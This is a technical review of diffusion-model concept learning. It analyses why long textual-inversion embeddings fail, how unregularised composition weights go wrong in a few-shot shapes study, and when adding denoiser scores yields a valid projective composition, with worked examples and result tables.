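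The problem arises in the text encoder, a transformer whose blocks update each word's vector using those of the other words in the prompt. In the designs Kim and colleagues analysed, each block rescales a copy of the vector to a standard length, computes an update from the copy, and adds the update to the original. A very long vector disrupts this procedure in two ways.

A very long word embedding drowns out the signal for word order. The encoder's input for a word is the sum mv + p, where m is the length of the word's embedding, v is its direction, and p is a vector that marks the word's position in the sentence. After rescaling, the contribution of p is roughly proportional to ‖p‖/m. If p has a length of 0.1, it is a quarter as long as an ordinary word embedding, but only 1/200 as long as one with m = 20.

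To test this, Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict a word's position from the rescaled vector. It was always right for ordinary words. Its accuracy fell quickly as they lengthened the embeddings, and was close to zero for embeddings from ordinary textual inversion.

The other effect is that a long vector is hard to turn. The updates have a limited size because the encoder computes them from rescaled copies, so they change the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Let S be the sum of the largest possible updates over all blocks, and let ‖x‖ be the length of the vector at the start. If ‖x‖ is greater than S, then the total change in direction is at most

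90° × S/(‖x‖ − S)

For example, if S = 2 and a vector has length 20, the whole encoder can turn it by at most 90° × 2/18 = 10°. At length 40 the limit is about 4.7°. An ordinary embedding of length 0.4 is shorter than S, so the formula sets no limit on how far it can turn. A word's meaning in context depends on these changes in direction, so a vector that hardly turns carries little information from the rest of the prompt.

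Kim and colleagues did not report S for a real encoder, but they measured how much each block turned the embeddings. The average was 21.33° for embeddings from ordinary inversion and 33.52° for those from their own method, which have a normal length. The difference has the predicted sign but is much smaller than the roughly fiftyfold difference in length.

The measurement also suggests that the formula's condition fails for these embeddings. In an encoder with twelve blocks, an average turn of 21.33° per block adds up to about 256°. If all the updates together were shorter than the vector, they could not turn it more than 90°. The formula therefore explains why longer vectors are harder to turn but does not predict how much they turn. The loss of the position signal has stronger experimental support.

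### Searching only for a direction

If length causes the damage and direction carries the meaning, an obvious remedy is to fix the length and search only for the direction. This is the idea of directional textual inversion. It starts from the embedding of a related word, such as "dog" for a particular dog, and sets the length to the average for the encoder's vocabulary. Each step of the search then does the following:

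1. Compute how the denoising error changes with the embedding's direction, as in ordinary inversion.
2. Add a small constant pull towards the related word.
3. Discard the part of the resulting gradient that would only lengthen or shorten the vector.
4. Move a fixed distance against what remains, and restore the vector to its set length.

The pull comes from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which directions are plausible before the search uses any images. Kim and colleagues used the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for directions. Its density is proportional to exp(κ μ·v), where μ is the direction of the related word and κ sets the strength of the preference. The logarithm of this density is linear in v, so its gradient is κμ everywhere. The pull is therefore constant and takes almost no computation.

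They tested the method on a standard set of personal objects and pets, generating four images for each of 40 prompts per subject. One automatic score measured how closely the images resembled the subject, and another measured how well they matched the prompt. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used text-to-image model.

| Search method | Likeness to the subject | Match to the text |
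|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 |
| Ordinary inversion, rescaled afterwards | 0.243 | 0.466 |
| Fixed length, no prior (κ = 0) | 0.507 | 0.436 |
| Fixed length, standard prior (κ = 0.0001) | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| Fixed length, strong prior (κ = 0.0005) | 0.278 | 0.688 |

Shortening the embedding after an ordinary search improved the match to the text but lost more than half of the likeness, because the direction found at the original length did not work as well at another. Fixing the length from the beginning kept most of the likeness. This fits the earlier success of Alaluf and colleagues, who rescaled during training rather than afterwards.

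Length matters too. With the standard prior but a length of 5, the scores were 0.383 and 0.373, both lower than at the average length. With the shortest length in the vocabulary, the method almost stopped working (0.030 and 0.074).

On Stable Diffusion XL, the standard version gained 0.230 in match to the text and lost 0.111 in likeness. The result was better on the 1.6-billion-parameter version of SANA 1.5, a newer model with a different text encoder, where the match to the text rose from 0.621 to 0.744 and likeness stayed almost the same (0.480 and 0.479).

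Comparisons with other improved methods are less one-sided. CrossInit, an earlier variant of textual inversion, scored 0.545 for likeness and 0.464 for text on Stable Diffusion XL, a result some users would prefer. It fell behind on SANA. Kim and colleagues also compared their method with three others, including the one by Alaluf and colleagues, on two older versions of Stable Diffusion. On both versions, every method that scored higher on likeness scored lower on text. Their claim to the best balance therefore depends on how much a user values likeness relative to text.

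Directional inversion did better with people than on the automatic scores. In a survey with 96 valid participants, its images were the most popular choice for both match to the text and likeness to the subject. The automatic likeness score may therefore exaggerate how much likeness the method loses.

The method still had trouble with subjects that have fine detail, such as a patterned backpack, and with prompts that change the subject itself, such as making it purple or wet. When a prompt contained several learned concepts, it sometimes gave one concept's attribute to another. The results also depend on the choice of related word. When a vision-language model chose the words, likeness to the subject on Stable Diffusion XL rose from 0.450 to 0.520, but match to the text fell from 0.522 to 0.391.

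### Staying close to what the model knows

The last three rows of the table show the trade-off most clearly because they differ only in the strength of the prior. A stronger prior pulls the embedding closer to a familiar word, and so closer to the training data. The embedding then combines better with other words but captures less of what makes the subject different from that familiar word.

Judging by the t-SNE plot in *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling*, its learned embeddings seem to be at the cautious end of this scale, so runaway embeddings are an unlikely reason for the 0.44 on "circle". The learned embeddings also combined well with training concepts. When the team added a training relation to those for "square diagonal to triangle", the average accuracy was 0.80 ± 0.02, hardly lower than for the new concepts alone.

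The length problem would also take a different form in the shapes search. Its vectors enter the denoiser directly, so they never pass through the text encoder, where long embeddings lose their position signal and are harder to turn in a new direction. The search also combines concepts by adding denoiser outputs rather than by placing words together in a sentence. An overlong vector could still disrupt the denoiser, but the analysis of text encoders does not show how.

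The low score probably comes from the generator's limited range or the search for an embedding, rather than from ambiguity in the five examples. An embedding that made the generator copy those examples would have scored 1.0, because every copy would be a correct "circle".

A directional prior would probably not help much with "circle", because it needs a related word to pull towards and none of the twelve training descriptions is an obvious candidate. A strong pull towards any of them would favour arrangements the generator has already learned.

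## Combination weights learned without regularisation

Netanyahu and colleagues suspected that the concept "square right of circle and triangle above circle" scored only 0.32 because its composition weights had shrunk to zero or grown without limit. The loss function allows either outcome, as a few lines of algebra show.

### How a component stops learning

Take one demonstration with noise added, xₜ. Let dₖ = ε̂(xₜ, cₖ) − ε̂(xₜ, ∅) be the change that the embedding cₖ makes to the predicted noise, and let r = ε − ε̂(xₜ, ∅) be the part of the true noise that the unconditional prediction misses. The loss in *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* is the average, over demonstrations and noise, of

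L = ‖r − Σₖ ωₖdₖ‖²

Each step of the search moves every embedding and every weight a little way against its gradient. If e = r − Σₖ ωₖdₖ is the error that remains, the gradients are the averages of

- −2ωₖJₖᵀe for the embedding cₖ
- −2dₖ·e for the weight ωₖ

Here Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives that records how each number in the denoiser's output responds to each number in cₖ.

The embedding's gradient contains ωₖ as a factor. If ωₖ falls from 1.2 to 0.01, the same error moves the embedding 1/120 as far, and at zero the embedding stops moving. The search can easily shrink ωₖ like this because the embeddings start as random numbers, and a random embedding will often change the prediction in a way that doesn't help explain the demonstrations. The quickest way to reduce the loss is then to shrink that component's weight, which slows the improvement of its embedding.

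A weight ωₖ can recover from zero because its gradient does not contain ωₖ as a factor, and it will do so unless dₖ is, on average, unrelated to the remaining error. But a weight that stays near zero and keeps changing sign reverses the direction in which the embedding moves each time. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale every gradient by its recent size, can compensate for a small weight but not for these reversals. The shapes study adopted its joint search from Liu and colleagues, who described plain gradient steps with the same learning rate for weights and embeddings. Those steps do not compensate for small weights or for reversals.

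The loss depends only on the products ωₖdₖ, so it also leaves the size of a weight partly undetermined. If another embedding changes the prediction in the same direction but half as strongly, doubling the weight gives exactly the same loss. A learned weight of 5 is therefore not a fault in itself. A penalty on the weights alone may not work, because the search can shrink the weights and compensate by making the embeddings more extreme.

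### How weights become large

If the embeddings stay fixed and the search adjusts only the weights, the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, and minimising it is ordinary least-squares regression. There is a single solution unless one component's effect is an exact combination of the others'. The weights can't grow without limit in this case, but they can become large when two components have nearly the same effect.

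A two-dimensional example shows this. Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.99, 0.141), which point only 8° apart, and let the target be r = (1, 0.3). An exact fit requires

ω₁ + 0.99ω₂ = 1

0.141ω₂ = 0.3

so ω₂ is about 2.1 and ω₁ about −1.1. Only d₂ has anything in the second coordinate, so it needs a large weight to reach 0.3. That weight overshoots in the first coordinate, and the negative weight on d₁ cancels the excess.

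Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights. With a strength of 0.1, the search minimises

‖r − ω₁d₁ − ω₂d₂‖² + 0.1(ω₁² + ω₂²)

and the weights become about 0.34 and 0.63. The squared error rises from 0 to 0.046, which is small compared with the 1.09 that results from setting both weights to zero. The large weights of opposite sign therefore fit the target only slightly better than the moderate ones.

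The large weights are also less stable. If the target were (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0.3), the exact solution would move from −1.1 and 2.1 to 0.30 and 0.71, while the ridge solution would move only to 0.46 and 0.50. With five demonstrations, a difference of this size in the target could easily arise by chance. Large weights also magnify the denoiser's errors. If the two components have independent errors of equal size, the combined error is about 2.4 times that size with the exact solution and 0.7 times with the ridge solution.

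The ridge solution, however, recovers only 0.09 of the 0.3 in the second coordinate, although it reproduces the first almost perfectly (0.97). If the second coordinate distinguishes the new concept from the familiar ones, the penalty has removed most of what the search was meant to find.

Requiring the weights to sum to 1 hardly helps here, because large weights of opposite sign can still add up to 1. The best weights under that constraint are about −1.12 and 2.12. An effective constraint would have to limit each weight separately, for example by also forbidding negative values.

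Gradient descent gives some accidental protection. In the example, it corrects the sum of the two weights about 200 times faster than their difference, because changing the difference barely affects the loss. If it stops early, the sum will therefore be about right and the difference will still be close to its starting value.

When the embeddings can move too, the weights really can grow without limit. Put a weight of 1 − M on an embedding c and a weight of M on a second embedding c + u/M, which lies slightly away from it in some direction u. As M increases, the two embeddings approach each other, and their combined effect approaches

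d(c) + Ju

where Ju is the rate at which the denoiser's output changes as the embedding moves in direction u. If this limit fits the demonstrations better than any pair of finite weights, the loss keeps falling as the weights go from −9 and 10 to −99 and 100 and beyond, and the search has no minimum to reach.

### What extreme weights do to the generated data

The loss measures the combined prediction only at noisy versions of the demonstrations. The sampler also visits other points during generation, where a bad weight can do much more damage than one would expect from the loss.

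One-dimensional Gaussians make it possible to calculate the effect exactly. Let the unconditional data have mean 0 and variance 4, written N(0, 4), and let the data for the concept be N(2, 1). The score of N(0, 4) is −0.25x and the score of N(2, 1) is 2 − x. Guidance with weight ω gives

−0.25x + ω[(2 − x) + 0.25x] = 2ω − (0.25 + 0.75ω)x

A Gaussian with mean μ and precision P (one divided by the variance) has the score P(μ − x). The guided score is therefore the score of a Gaussian with precision 0.25 + 0.75ω and mean 2ω/(0.25 + 0.75ω).

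| Composition weight ω | Precision | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.10 | −4.00 | 3.16 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.8 | 1.60 | 2.25 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7.75 | 2.58 | 0.36 |

If the weight goes to zero, the output is unconditional data, which in the shapes domain would be an arrangement with no particular relation. If the weight grows without limit, the spread shrinks to zero and every sample ends up at 8/3 (about 2.67), well past the concept's mean of 2.

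Negative weights do more damage. At ω = −1/3 the precision is zero and the score equals −2/3 everywhere, so it pushes every sample towards smaller values without end. Below −1/3 the precision is negative and the supposed density increases in both directions. Its total is infinite, so no probability distribution has this score. A diffusion sampler would still return numbers, because it runs for a fixed number of steps, but they would not be samples from any target distribution. (As with ordinary guidance, a real sampler would not match the values in the table exactly.)

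When two concepts are combined with large weights of opposite sign, whether the result is a valid distribution depends on the concepts' variances as well as the weights. Suppose the concepts are N(2, 1) and N(2.2, 1), with weights −1.1 and 2.1. The precision is 0.25 + 0.75 × (−1.1 + 2.1) = 1 and the mean is −1.1 × 2 + 2.1 × 2.2 = 2.42. The result is a normal distribution whose mean lies beyond those of both concepts, which may be what a new concept needs. If the first concept instead has a variance of 0.5, the same weights give a precision of 0.25 − 1.1 × 1.75 + 2.1 × 0.75 = −0.1. Precision can't be negative, so the combination is no longer a valid distribution.

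### The components of the failed combination

For each combination of training relations, Netanyahu and colleagues tested what the two embeddings had learned. They generated 50 arrangements from each component alone and counted how many satisfied each of the two relations.

| Combination | First relation: component 1, component 2 | Second relation: component 1, component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle right of square, circle above square | 42%, 62% | 88%, 36% |
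| Square right of triangle, circle above triangle | 16%, 64% | 8%, 8% |
| Circle right of square, triangle above square | 10%, 48% | 86%, 40% |
| Square right of circle, triangle above circle (scored 0.32) | 14%, 90% | 2%, 60% |
| Circle right of triangle, triangle right of square | 0%, 92% | 64%, 14% |

In the last row, each component learned one relation, as hoped. In the failed combination, component 2 learned both relations and component 1 learned neither.

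Component 2 would apparently have done better alone. It satisfied one relation in 45 of 50 arrangements and the other in 30, so it must have satisfied both in at least 25. The two components combined satisfied both in only 16 of 50. The gap is a little under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but it suggests that component 1 made the results somewhat worse.

The score of 0.32 does not fit well with the simplest version of the explanation, in which a weight near zero could account for how little the embedding of component 1 learned. If the weight had stayed near zero, the pair would have behaved like component 2 alone and scored at least 0.50. The lower score fits better if component 1 ended up with a substantial weight, or if component 2's weight became too large or too small. This reasoning assumes two things that Netanyahu and colleagues did not specify: that the components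 came from the run that scored 0.32, and that component 2 had the same weight when tested alone.

Weak components can also combine successfully. For "square right of triangle and circle above triangle", neither component placed the circle above the triangle more than 8% of the time. Yet the four successful combinations averaged about 0.86 with learned weights, and none can have been far below that. If the components came from those runs, the pair regularly produced a relation that each component rarely produced alone. This is possible because the sampler follows the sum of the two components' effects, which can point towards the target even when neither effect does.

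### Learned and fixed weights

An alternative is to fix the weights in advance and search only for the embeddings. The table compares the two approaches and includes runs with a single component. The last column gives the best of four fixed values (1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8), which was 1.2 for the shapes and the roundabout and 1.6 for navigation.

| Test | One component, learned weight | Two components, learned weights | Two components, best fixed weight |
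|---|---|---|---|
| Two training relations combined | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New relations | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| "Diagonal" with a training relation | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Navigation, new starting positions | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Roundabout completed | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

A second component helped in every test, most of all for combinations of two relations, where a single embedding has to represent both. It was therefore worth adding, even though the extra freedom made the search harder to control.

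Fixed weights did better than learned ones in four of the five tests, with the largest gain on the combinations. The combinations' mean score with fixed weights was 0.90 with a standard error of 0.04, which is possible only if all five scored about 0.7 or higher. So "square right of circle and triangle above circle", which had failed with learned weights, rose from 0.32 to at least roughly that level. This is the best evidence that the fault was in the joint search, because the same frozen generator could produce the combination. But the fixed-weight search was a separate run, and another attempt with learned weights might have succeeded too.

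The comparison also favours fixed weights in another way, because the team picked the fixed value from a grid after seeing the results. On the new relations, the four values gave accuracies of 0.82, 0.80, 0.66 and 0.61, an average of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for learned weights. In navigation, the grid averaged about 0.67, the same as learned weights. On the roundabout, the completion rate was between 4% and 18% with fixed values and 24% with learned weights. The crash rate was between 38% and 48% with fixed values and 32% with learned weights. Someone choosing a single fixed value without testing it first could expect to do no better than with learned weights, and considerably worse on the roundabout.

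The row for "diagonal" with a training relation also changes two things at once. In the learned-weight runs, the search learned the weights for "diagonal", and the team then added the training relation with a weight of 1. In the fixed-weight runs, every term had the same weight. The gap between 0.73 and 0.80 may therefore come partly from the weight on the training relation, which the search did not learn.

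### How to test the explanation

Netanyahu and colleagues did not test their explanation by adding a penalty. A direct test would repeat the search for the failed combination with the same demonstrations and the same starting embeddings, and add the term

λ[(ω₁ − 1.2)² + (ω₂ − 1.2)²]

to the loss. With λ = 0 this is the original search, and with a very large λ it is the search with fixed weights. The penalty should pull towards a value known to work, such as 1.2, because a pull towards zero would encourage the weights to vanish.

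The test would need perhaps twenty random starts for each value of λ, and would record the weights and the size of each component's effect during the search. If the explanation is right, the low-scoring runs at λ = 0 should have extreme weights, and a moderate penalty should prevent most of them. If runs with ordinary weights fail just as often, the embeddings are at fault. Concept learning took one to two hours on one workstation graphics card, so the 100 runs needed for five values of λ would take 100 to 200 hours.

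A check that needs much less computation would skip the new search, reuse the two embeddings from the failed run with both weights set to 1.2, and generate another 50 arrangements. A large improvement would show that the embeddings were good enough and the weights were wrong. If the results didn't improve, the reason would be less clear, because the search had fitted the embeddings to the old weights.

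### Penalties and bounds in related methods

Methods that combine fine-tuned models face a similar problem, and the effect of learning without a constraint has been measured for some of them. These methods add up changes to a model's parameters rather than denoiser outputs. The changes are fixed before the search begins, so only the coefficients have to be learned.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, combined LoRA modules, which are small sets of matrices that adapt a frozen language model to one task. For each new task, they drew 20 modules at random from a collection of nearly 200 and searched for 20 coefficients using five examples. They added a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the absolute coefficients, and limited each coefficient to between −1.5 and 1.5. A module is a product of two matrices, AᵢBᵢ, and the combination is

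(Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ)(Σᵢ wᵢBᵢ)

Each coefficient appears in both factors, so a coefficient of 1.5 multiplies a module's own contribution by 2.25. The coefficients started at zero, where the gradient of this product is also zero, so plain gradient descent would never have changed them. Huang and colleagues chose a method that tries random variations and requires no gradients, because it saves memory and time.

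On 27 difficult language tasks, the method averaged 34.7%, compared with 27.0% for the unadapted model. Removing the bound on the coefficients lowered the average only to 33.5%, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 17.7% on questions about dates and from 62.8% to 55.5% on a task about adjective order. Most tasks hardly changed, and movie recommendation improved from 55.3% to 59.3%. The bound protects against an occasional bad search. The shapes results look similar, with one combination far below the rest.

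Huang and colleagues found that most of the variation between runs came from which modules they had drawn. With the modules fixed, changing the random seed for the search made little difference. The shapes search learns its components together with their weights, so both sources of variation affect it.

The clearest measurements of a penalty's effect come from model merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model into a single model. The usual method subtracts the base model's parameters from those of each fine-tuned version, multiplies each difference by a coefficient, and adds the results to the base model. *Expert Merging* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) learned a separate coefficient for each layer of each fine-tuned version. It trained the merged model to imitate each fine-tuned version on that version's task, using only five or ten unlabelled examples per task.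 The penalty was proportional to the coefficients' average distance from their starting value, which was 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the model.

They varied the penalty strength γ from 0 to 10 on the language model Mistral-7B and two models that process images and text. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Model | No penalty | Best penalty | Strongest penalty (γ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 43.49 | 56.61 (γ = 5) | 55.93 |
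| Qwen2-VL | 63.06 | 63.34 (γ = 0.8) | 62.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.85 | 47.43 (γ = 0.8) | 46.57 |

For InternVL2.5 and Mistral-7B, every penalty in the sweep was better than none, and too strong a penalty lowered scores far less than using no penalty. Without the penalty, InternVL2.5 mostly got worse at finding objects in images from a description. On one such benchmark, it scored 32.46 without the penalty and 79.08 with the best one. The penalty hardly mattered for Qwen2-VL, whose scores varied by only about half a point across all settings. InternVL2.5 without the penalty scored 43.49 in the sweep but 47.57 in a separate comparison by Zhang and colleagues, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

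These results make the explanation for the 0.32 more plausible, because they show that coefficients learned from only a few examples can go badly wrong. They also support penalising coefficients for moving away from a good starting value. But Zhang and colleagues started from coefficients already known to work for merging, while the shapes search starts with random embeddings, for which no good weights exist yet.

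A well-behaved search for coefficients doesn't help if the components point in the wrong direction. *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) showed this with a method that corrects an existing merged model. They estimated how the model's outputs would change if they added a little of each task's parameter difference, and then treated these changes as constant. This makes the search for coefficients convex, so it can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and a ridge penalty around the current coefficients guarantees a single best solution. They also set upper and lower limits on the coefficients, but none came near them in the final runs.

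On six image-classification tasks, this correction raised average accuracy by 3.10 points. When Hidekel and Raviv estimated the changes at the original pretrained model instead of the merged one, but kept the rest of the method, including the penalty and the convex search, accuracy fell to 3.78 points below the uncorrected model. Neither the penalty nor the search could make up for the wrong directions. In the shapes search, a penalty on the weights would likewise not help an embedding that had failed to learn either relation.

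Constraints can also be too tight. *CoMerge* (2026) reports that replacing separate coefficients for each parameter matrix with a single one per task lowered the average score slightly, from 0.9968 to 0.9822. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss from tuning only the coefficients. They noted that this is already a strong constraint, because it can produce only models that are weighted sums of the given parameter differences. When they trained all the parameters of merged models on the same data that others use to choose coefficients, accuracy on nine image tasks rose by 9 to 20 points, depending on the merging method. The gain disappeared when they kept only the part of each change that different coefficients could have produced.

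With nine tasks, full training was better even at one example per class, but that still meant 856 examples. With two tasks and 53 classes, choosing coefficients was better when data were scarcest, and full training overtook it as data increased. Yang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A tight constraint rules out some good solutions, while a loose one lets the result depend too much on the particular examples. The shapes search had five demonstrations, compared with 53 examples at one per class in the two-task experiment, so it is where a constraint is most likely to help.

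## When adding concepts produces the intended combination

Even with good embeddings and sensible weights, adding denoiser outputs does not always produce an image that has every concept. Suppose one diffusion model has learned images with a single object in the lower left corner, and another has learned images with a single object in the upper right. Ideally, adding their outputs would give images with both objects. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens and when it can't.

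### Why multiplying distributions is not enough

Adding the two scores gives the score of the product p₁(x)p₂(x), which is zero wherever either factor is zero. Neither model was trained on images with two objects, so such images have zero probability under both models and under their product. In this example the product is zero everywhere, because no image has its only object in two corners at once.

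The usual rule, which Liu and colleagues derived in 2022, also divides by the unconditional distribution:

p(x | c₁)p(x | c₂)/p(x)

Bradley and colleagues call this the Bayes composition. It assumes that the conditions are independent given the image, which is true here because the image determines whether each corner has an object. But if every training image has one object, no image in p(x) meets both conditions. Two-object images still have zero probability under each conditional distribution, so dividing by p(x) does not help.

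A real sampler always returns something, since noise makes every density positive and networks do not learn exact zeros. Bradley and colleagues show what to expect with a small calculation. Suppose the data are lists of n numbers, where condition i sets the i-th number to 1 and the rest to 0, with some Gaussian noise added. The goal is a list of all 1s. By symmetry, we need only consider lists whose numbers all have the same value α. For such a list, all n conditional densities are equal, so each equals their average, which is the unconditional density. Every ratio p(x | cᵢ)/p(x) is then 1, leaving only the unconditional density in the formula. Among these lists, that density peaks at α = 1/n, so with four conditions the most likely list is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). If the rule instead divides by a density centred on all zeros, the peak moves to α = 1, as intended.

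### Projective composition

Neither rule can describe the two-object image that people want, so Bradley and colleagues began with a definition of success. For each distribution pᵢ, the user picks a function Πᵢ that extracts the aspect to preserve. A distribution p̂ is a projective composition if, for every i,

Πᵢ(x) has the same distribution under p̂ as under pᵢ

In the example, Π₁ extracts the pixels around the lower left corner and Π₂ extracts those around the upper right. Images with an object in both of these corners then satisfy the definition, even though they are impossible under both p₁ and p₂. For an oil painting of a particular dog, one function would extract the style and the other the subject.

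The definition does not give a way to build p̂, and sometimes no suitable p̂ exists. "Photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" both determine the subject of a picture, and adding their scores in Stable Diffusion XL gave strange results. Adding the scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" produced the intended combination.

### A condition under which adding scores works

The general form of the rule has a background distribution p_b in place of the unconditional one:

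p̂(x) ∝ p_b(x) ∏ᵢ [pᵢ(x)/p_b(x)]

In terms of scores, this is the weighted sum used throughout the field, with every composition weight set to 1 and the background's score in place of the unconditional score. Bradley and colleagues proved that it gives a projective composition if the pixels divide into separate groups, one for each concept and one for everything else, such that:

1. Under pᵢ, the pixels in group i are independent of all other pixels.
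2. Under the background, the groups are independent of one another.
3. Outside group i, pᵢ has the same distribution as the background.

One could sample from pᵢ by drawing a background image and pasting new content into group i. The ratio pᵢ/p_b then depends only on the pixels in group i, because the factors for the other pixels cancel. Multiplying p_b by all the ratios replaces the content of each group and leaves the remaining pixels unchanged.

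The result also holds during sampling. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so groups of pixels that were independent stay independent at every noise level. An ordinary sampler therefore produces the right distribution, even if no one specifies which pixels belong to which group.

The choice of background matters because pᵢ must match the background outside its group. If the images for the lower left corner are empty everywhere else, the background must be an empty scene. The unconditional distribution is a poor substitute because each of its images has an object somewhere.

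### Three experiments with object placement

Bradley and colleagues tested this on CLEVR, a standard set of computer-drawn scenes with simple solid objects. They trained models to place an object at a given location, then tried combining up to nine locations without guidance.

| Images for each location | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object there, nothing elsewhere | Empty scene | Worked for several objects, then got worse |
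| One object there, nothing elsewhere | Unconditional: one object at a random location | Failed, often with no objects at all |
| One object there, up to four others at random | Unconditional: one to five objects at random locations | Worked beyond five objects, with artefacts at high numbers |

The top two rows use the same distributions for each location, so their results differ only because of the background. The empty images in the middle row resemble the result of the calculation with lists, where the Bayes composition spreads a little of each concept everywhere instead of producing every concept in full.

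Even with an empty background, the condition holds only approximately, because objects cast shadows on each other and can hide each other. These effects matter more as the scene gains objects, which probably explains the decline.

In the last row, the Bayes composition worked because the scenes were cluttered. When each image has one required object and several others placed independently, the unconditional distribution is almost the same as one of only independently placed objects, which is a suitable background. For n locations, each occupied with probability q, Bradley and colleagues showed that the mean squared relative difference between the unconditional distribution and the ideal background is (1 − q)/(nq). With q = 0.3, this is 0.26 for nine locations and 0.026 for ninety. Photographs usually contain many things, so this may also explain why the Bayes composition often works in text-to-image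 models.

The evidence consists of sample images, without success rates, so it shows clear successes and failures but not how quickly quality falls.

### Colours that combine and colours that do not

For colours, the groups can be colour channels rather than regions of the image. Bradley and colleagues tried to generate scenes with a yellow object and one of another colour. Yellow combined well with blue, cyan and magenta, but not with red, green, brown or grey.

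The CLEVR background is grey. Yellow objects differ from it mainly in having very little blue, so the condition requires the colour added to yellow to leave the blue channel as it is in the background. Blue, cyan and magenta objects do this because their blue values are similar to the background's. The same reasoning fits red, which combined only with cyan.

In a simpler experiment with flat squares, red, green and blue squares combined correctly, but red and yellow always gave a single yellow square. In RGB values, red is (1, 0, 0) and yellow is (1, 1, 0), so they overlap in the red channel.

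Most concepts don't correspond to a set of pixels or channels. Bradley and colleagues extended their result to any concepts that separate after an invertible change of variables, for instance into style and content. The composition rule gives the correct distribution in the new variables, even if those variables are unknown. This should cover every pair of colours, since a linear transformation can separate red from yellow. But the theorem describes the distribution at zero noise, not how to generate samples from it.

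### Multiplying before or after adding noise

As with strong guidance, the order of multiplying densities and adding noise matters. The correct target multiplies the clean densities first, but adding denoiser outputs multiplies densities that already contain noise. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* that the two results generally differ at every noise level above zero.

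The product of the distributions N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) is N(1, 0.5). Adding noise with variance v to this product raises its variance to 0.5 + v. If the noise is added to each distribution before multiplying, each has variance 1 + v, and their product has variance (1 + v)/2. At v = 1, the correct variance is 1.5, but the summed scores correspond to a variance of 1, so they pull samples towards the centre too strongly.

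The error persists to the end of sampling. With exact scores, tiny steps and a high starting noise level, both stochastic and deterministic samplers get the mean right but the variance wrong. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step ends with a variance of 1/3 instead of 1/2, and a deterministic sampler does worse, with almost all its samples at 1.

Du and colleagues concluded that the error came from the sampler, not the model. They correct it by taking several Langevin steps at each noise level. Each step moves the sample slightly along the summed score and adds a little fresh noise, which brings the samples closer to the distribution defined by the summed scores. That distribution gradually becomes the correct product as the noise falls to zero, so samples that stay close to it throughout end up following the correct product. In the example, enough Langevin steps at zero noise would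 restore the variance to 0.5.

Langevin steps of finite size introduce a small error. A Metropolis test can correct it by accepting or rejecting each step, but the test requires the ratio of two densities, which an ordinary denoiser does not provide. Du and colleagues therefore also trained networks to output an energy, a single number whose gradient gives the score.

Evidence from 2025 on these corrections is mixed. Bradley and colleagues found that Langevin steps at zero noise worked on a synthetic problem where a standard sampler failed. Taking three Langevin steps after each of 100 denoising steps also improved the picture of the dog with the red hat. But similar corrections did not help with the overlapping colours in CLEVR.

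They proved that the distribution described by the summed scores can change abruptly as the noise falls, even when each concept's own distribution changes smoothly. In their example, the correct combination has four clusters, each with a probability of 1/4. With the settings they used for their plots, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 moves nearly all the probability to two of them. Samples that follow the distribution down to that noise level end up in those two clusters, with almost no noise left to carry them to the others. The standard sampler produced very few samples in the other two clusters. When the concepts overlapped less, it undersampled those clusters only slightly.

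### What the shapes data allow

*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* uses the unconditional prediction as its background, so its rule is the Bayes composition with adjustable weights. By Bayes' rule, the target for two training relations is

p̂(x) ∝ p(x)·p(c₁ | x)^ω₁·p(c₂ | x)^ω₂

where p(c | x) is the probability that arrangement x has the label c. Every label is true, so p(c | x) is zero if the relation does not hold in x. For any positive weights, the target therefore contains exactly those training arrangements that satisfy both relations. If there are none, it is zero everywhere, as in the example with the two corners.

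The published rules for generating the data permit such arrangements. For example, a circle at (1.5, 1.5), a square at (3.5, 1.5) and a triangle at (1.5, 3.5), all with radius 0.5, form a valid training example of "square right of circle" in which the triangle is also above the circle. The only check the study describes for the training arrangements is that shapes do not overlap. The study describes screening the demonstrations of new tasks for unintended relations, but not the training data. It also does not describe how the program placed the third shape.

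If the program placed the triangle at random, accidental relations would be common. In an example labelled "square right of circle", the triangle's centre would be higher than the circle's with probability 1/2. The horizontal distance between the two centres would be no more than the triangle's radius with probability of about 0.24, averaged over radii from 0.3 to 1. The triangle would therefore be above the circle in about 12% of these examples, or roughly 10% after excluding overlaps. About 11,000 examples divided evenly among twelve labels is some 900 per label, so around 200 examples labelled "square right of circle" or "triangle above circle" would satisfy both relations.

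In that case, only the descriptions of the combinations are new. The training data already contained arrangements of this kind, and the mean accuracy of 0.90 with fixed weights shows that the method can pick them out. This would resemble the cluttered CLEVR scenes, where the Bayes composition worked. If the program did exclude accidental relations, the 0.90 is more impressive, because the ideal target would be empty and the network must have generalised beyond it. A few lines of code could determine which case holds by counting the training arrangements that satisfy two relations.

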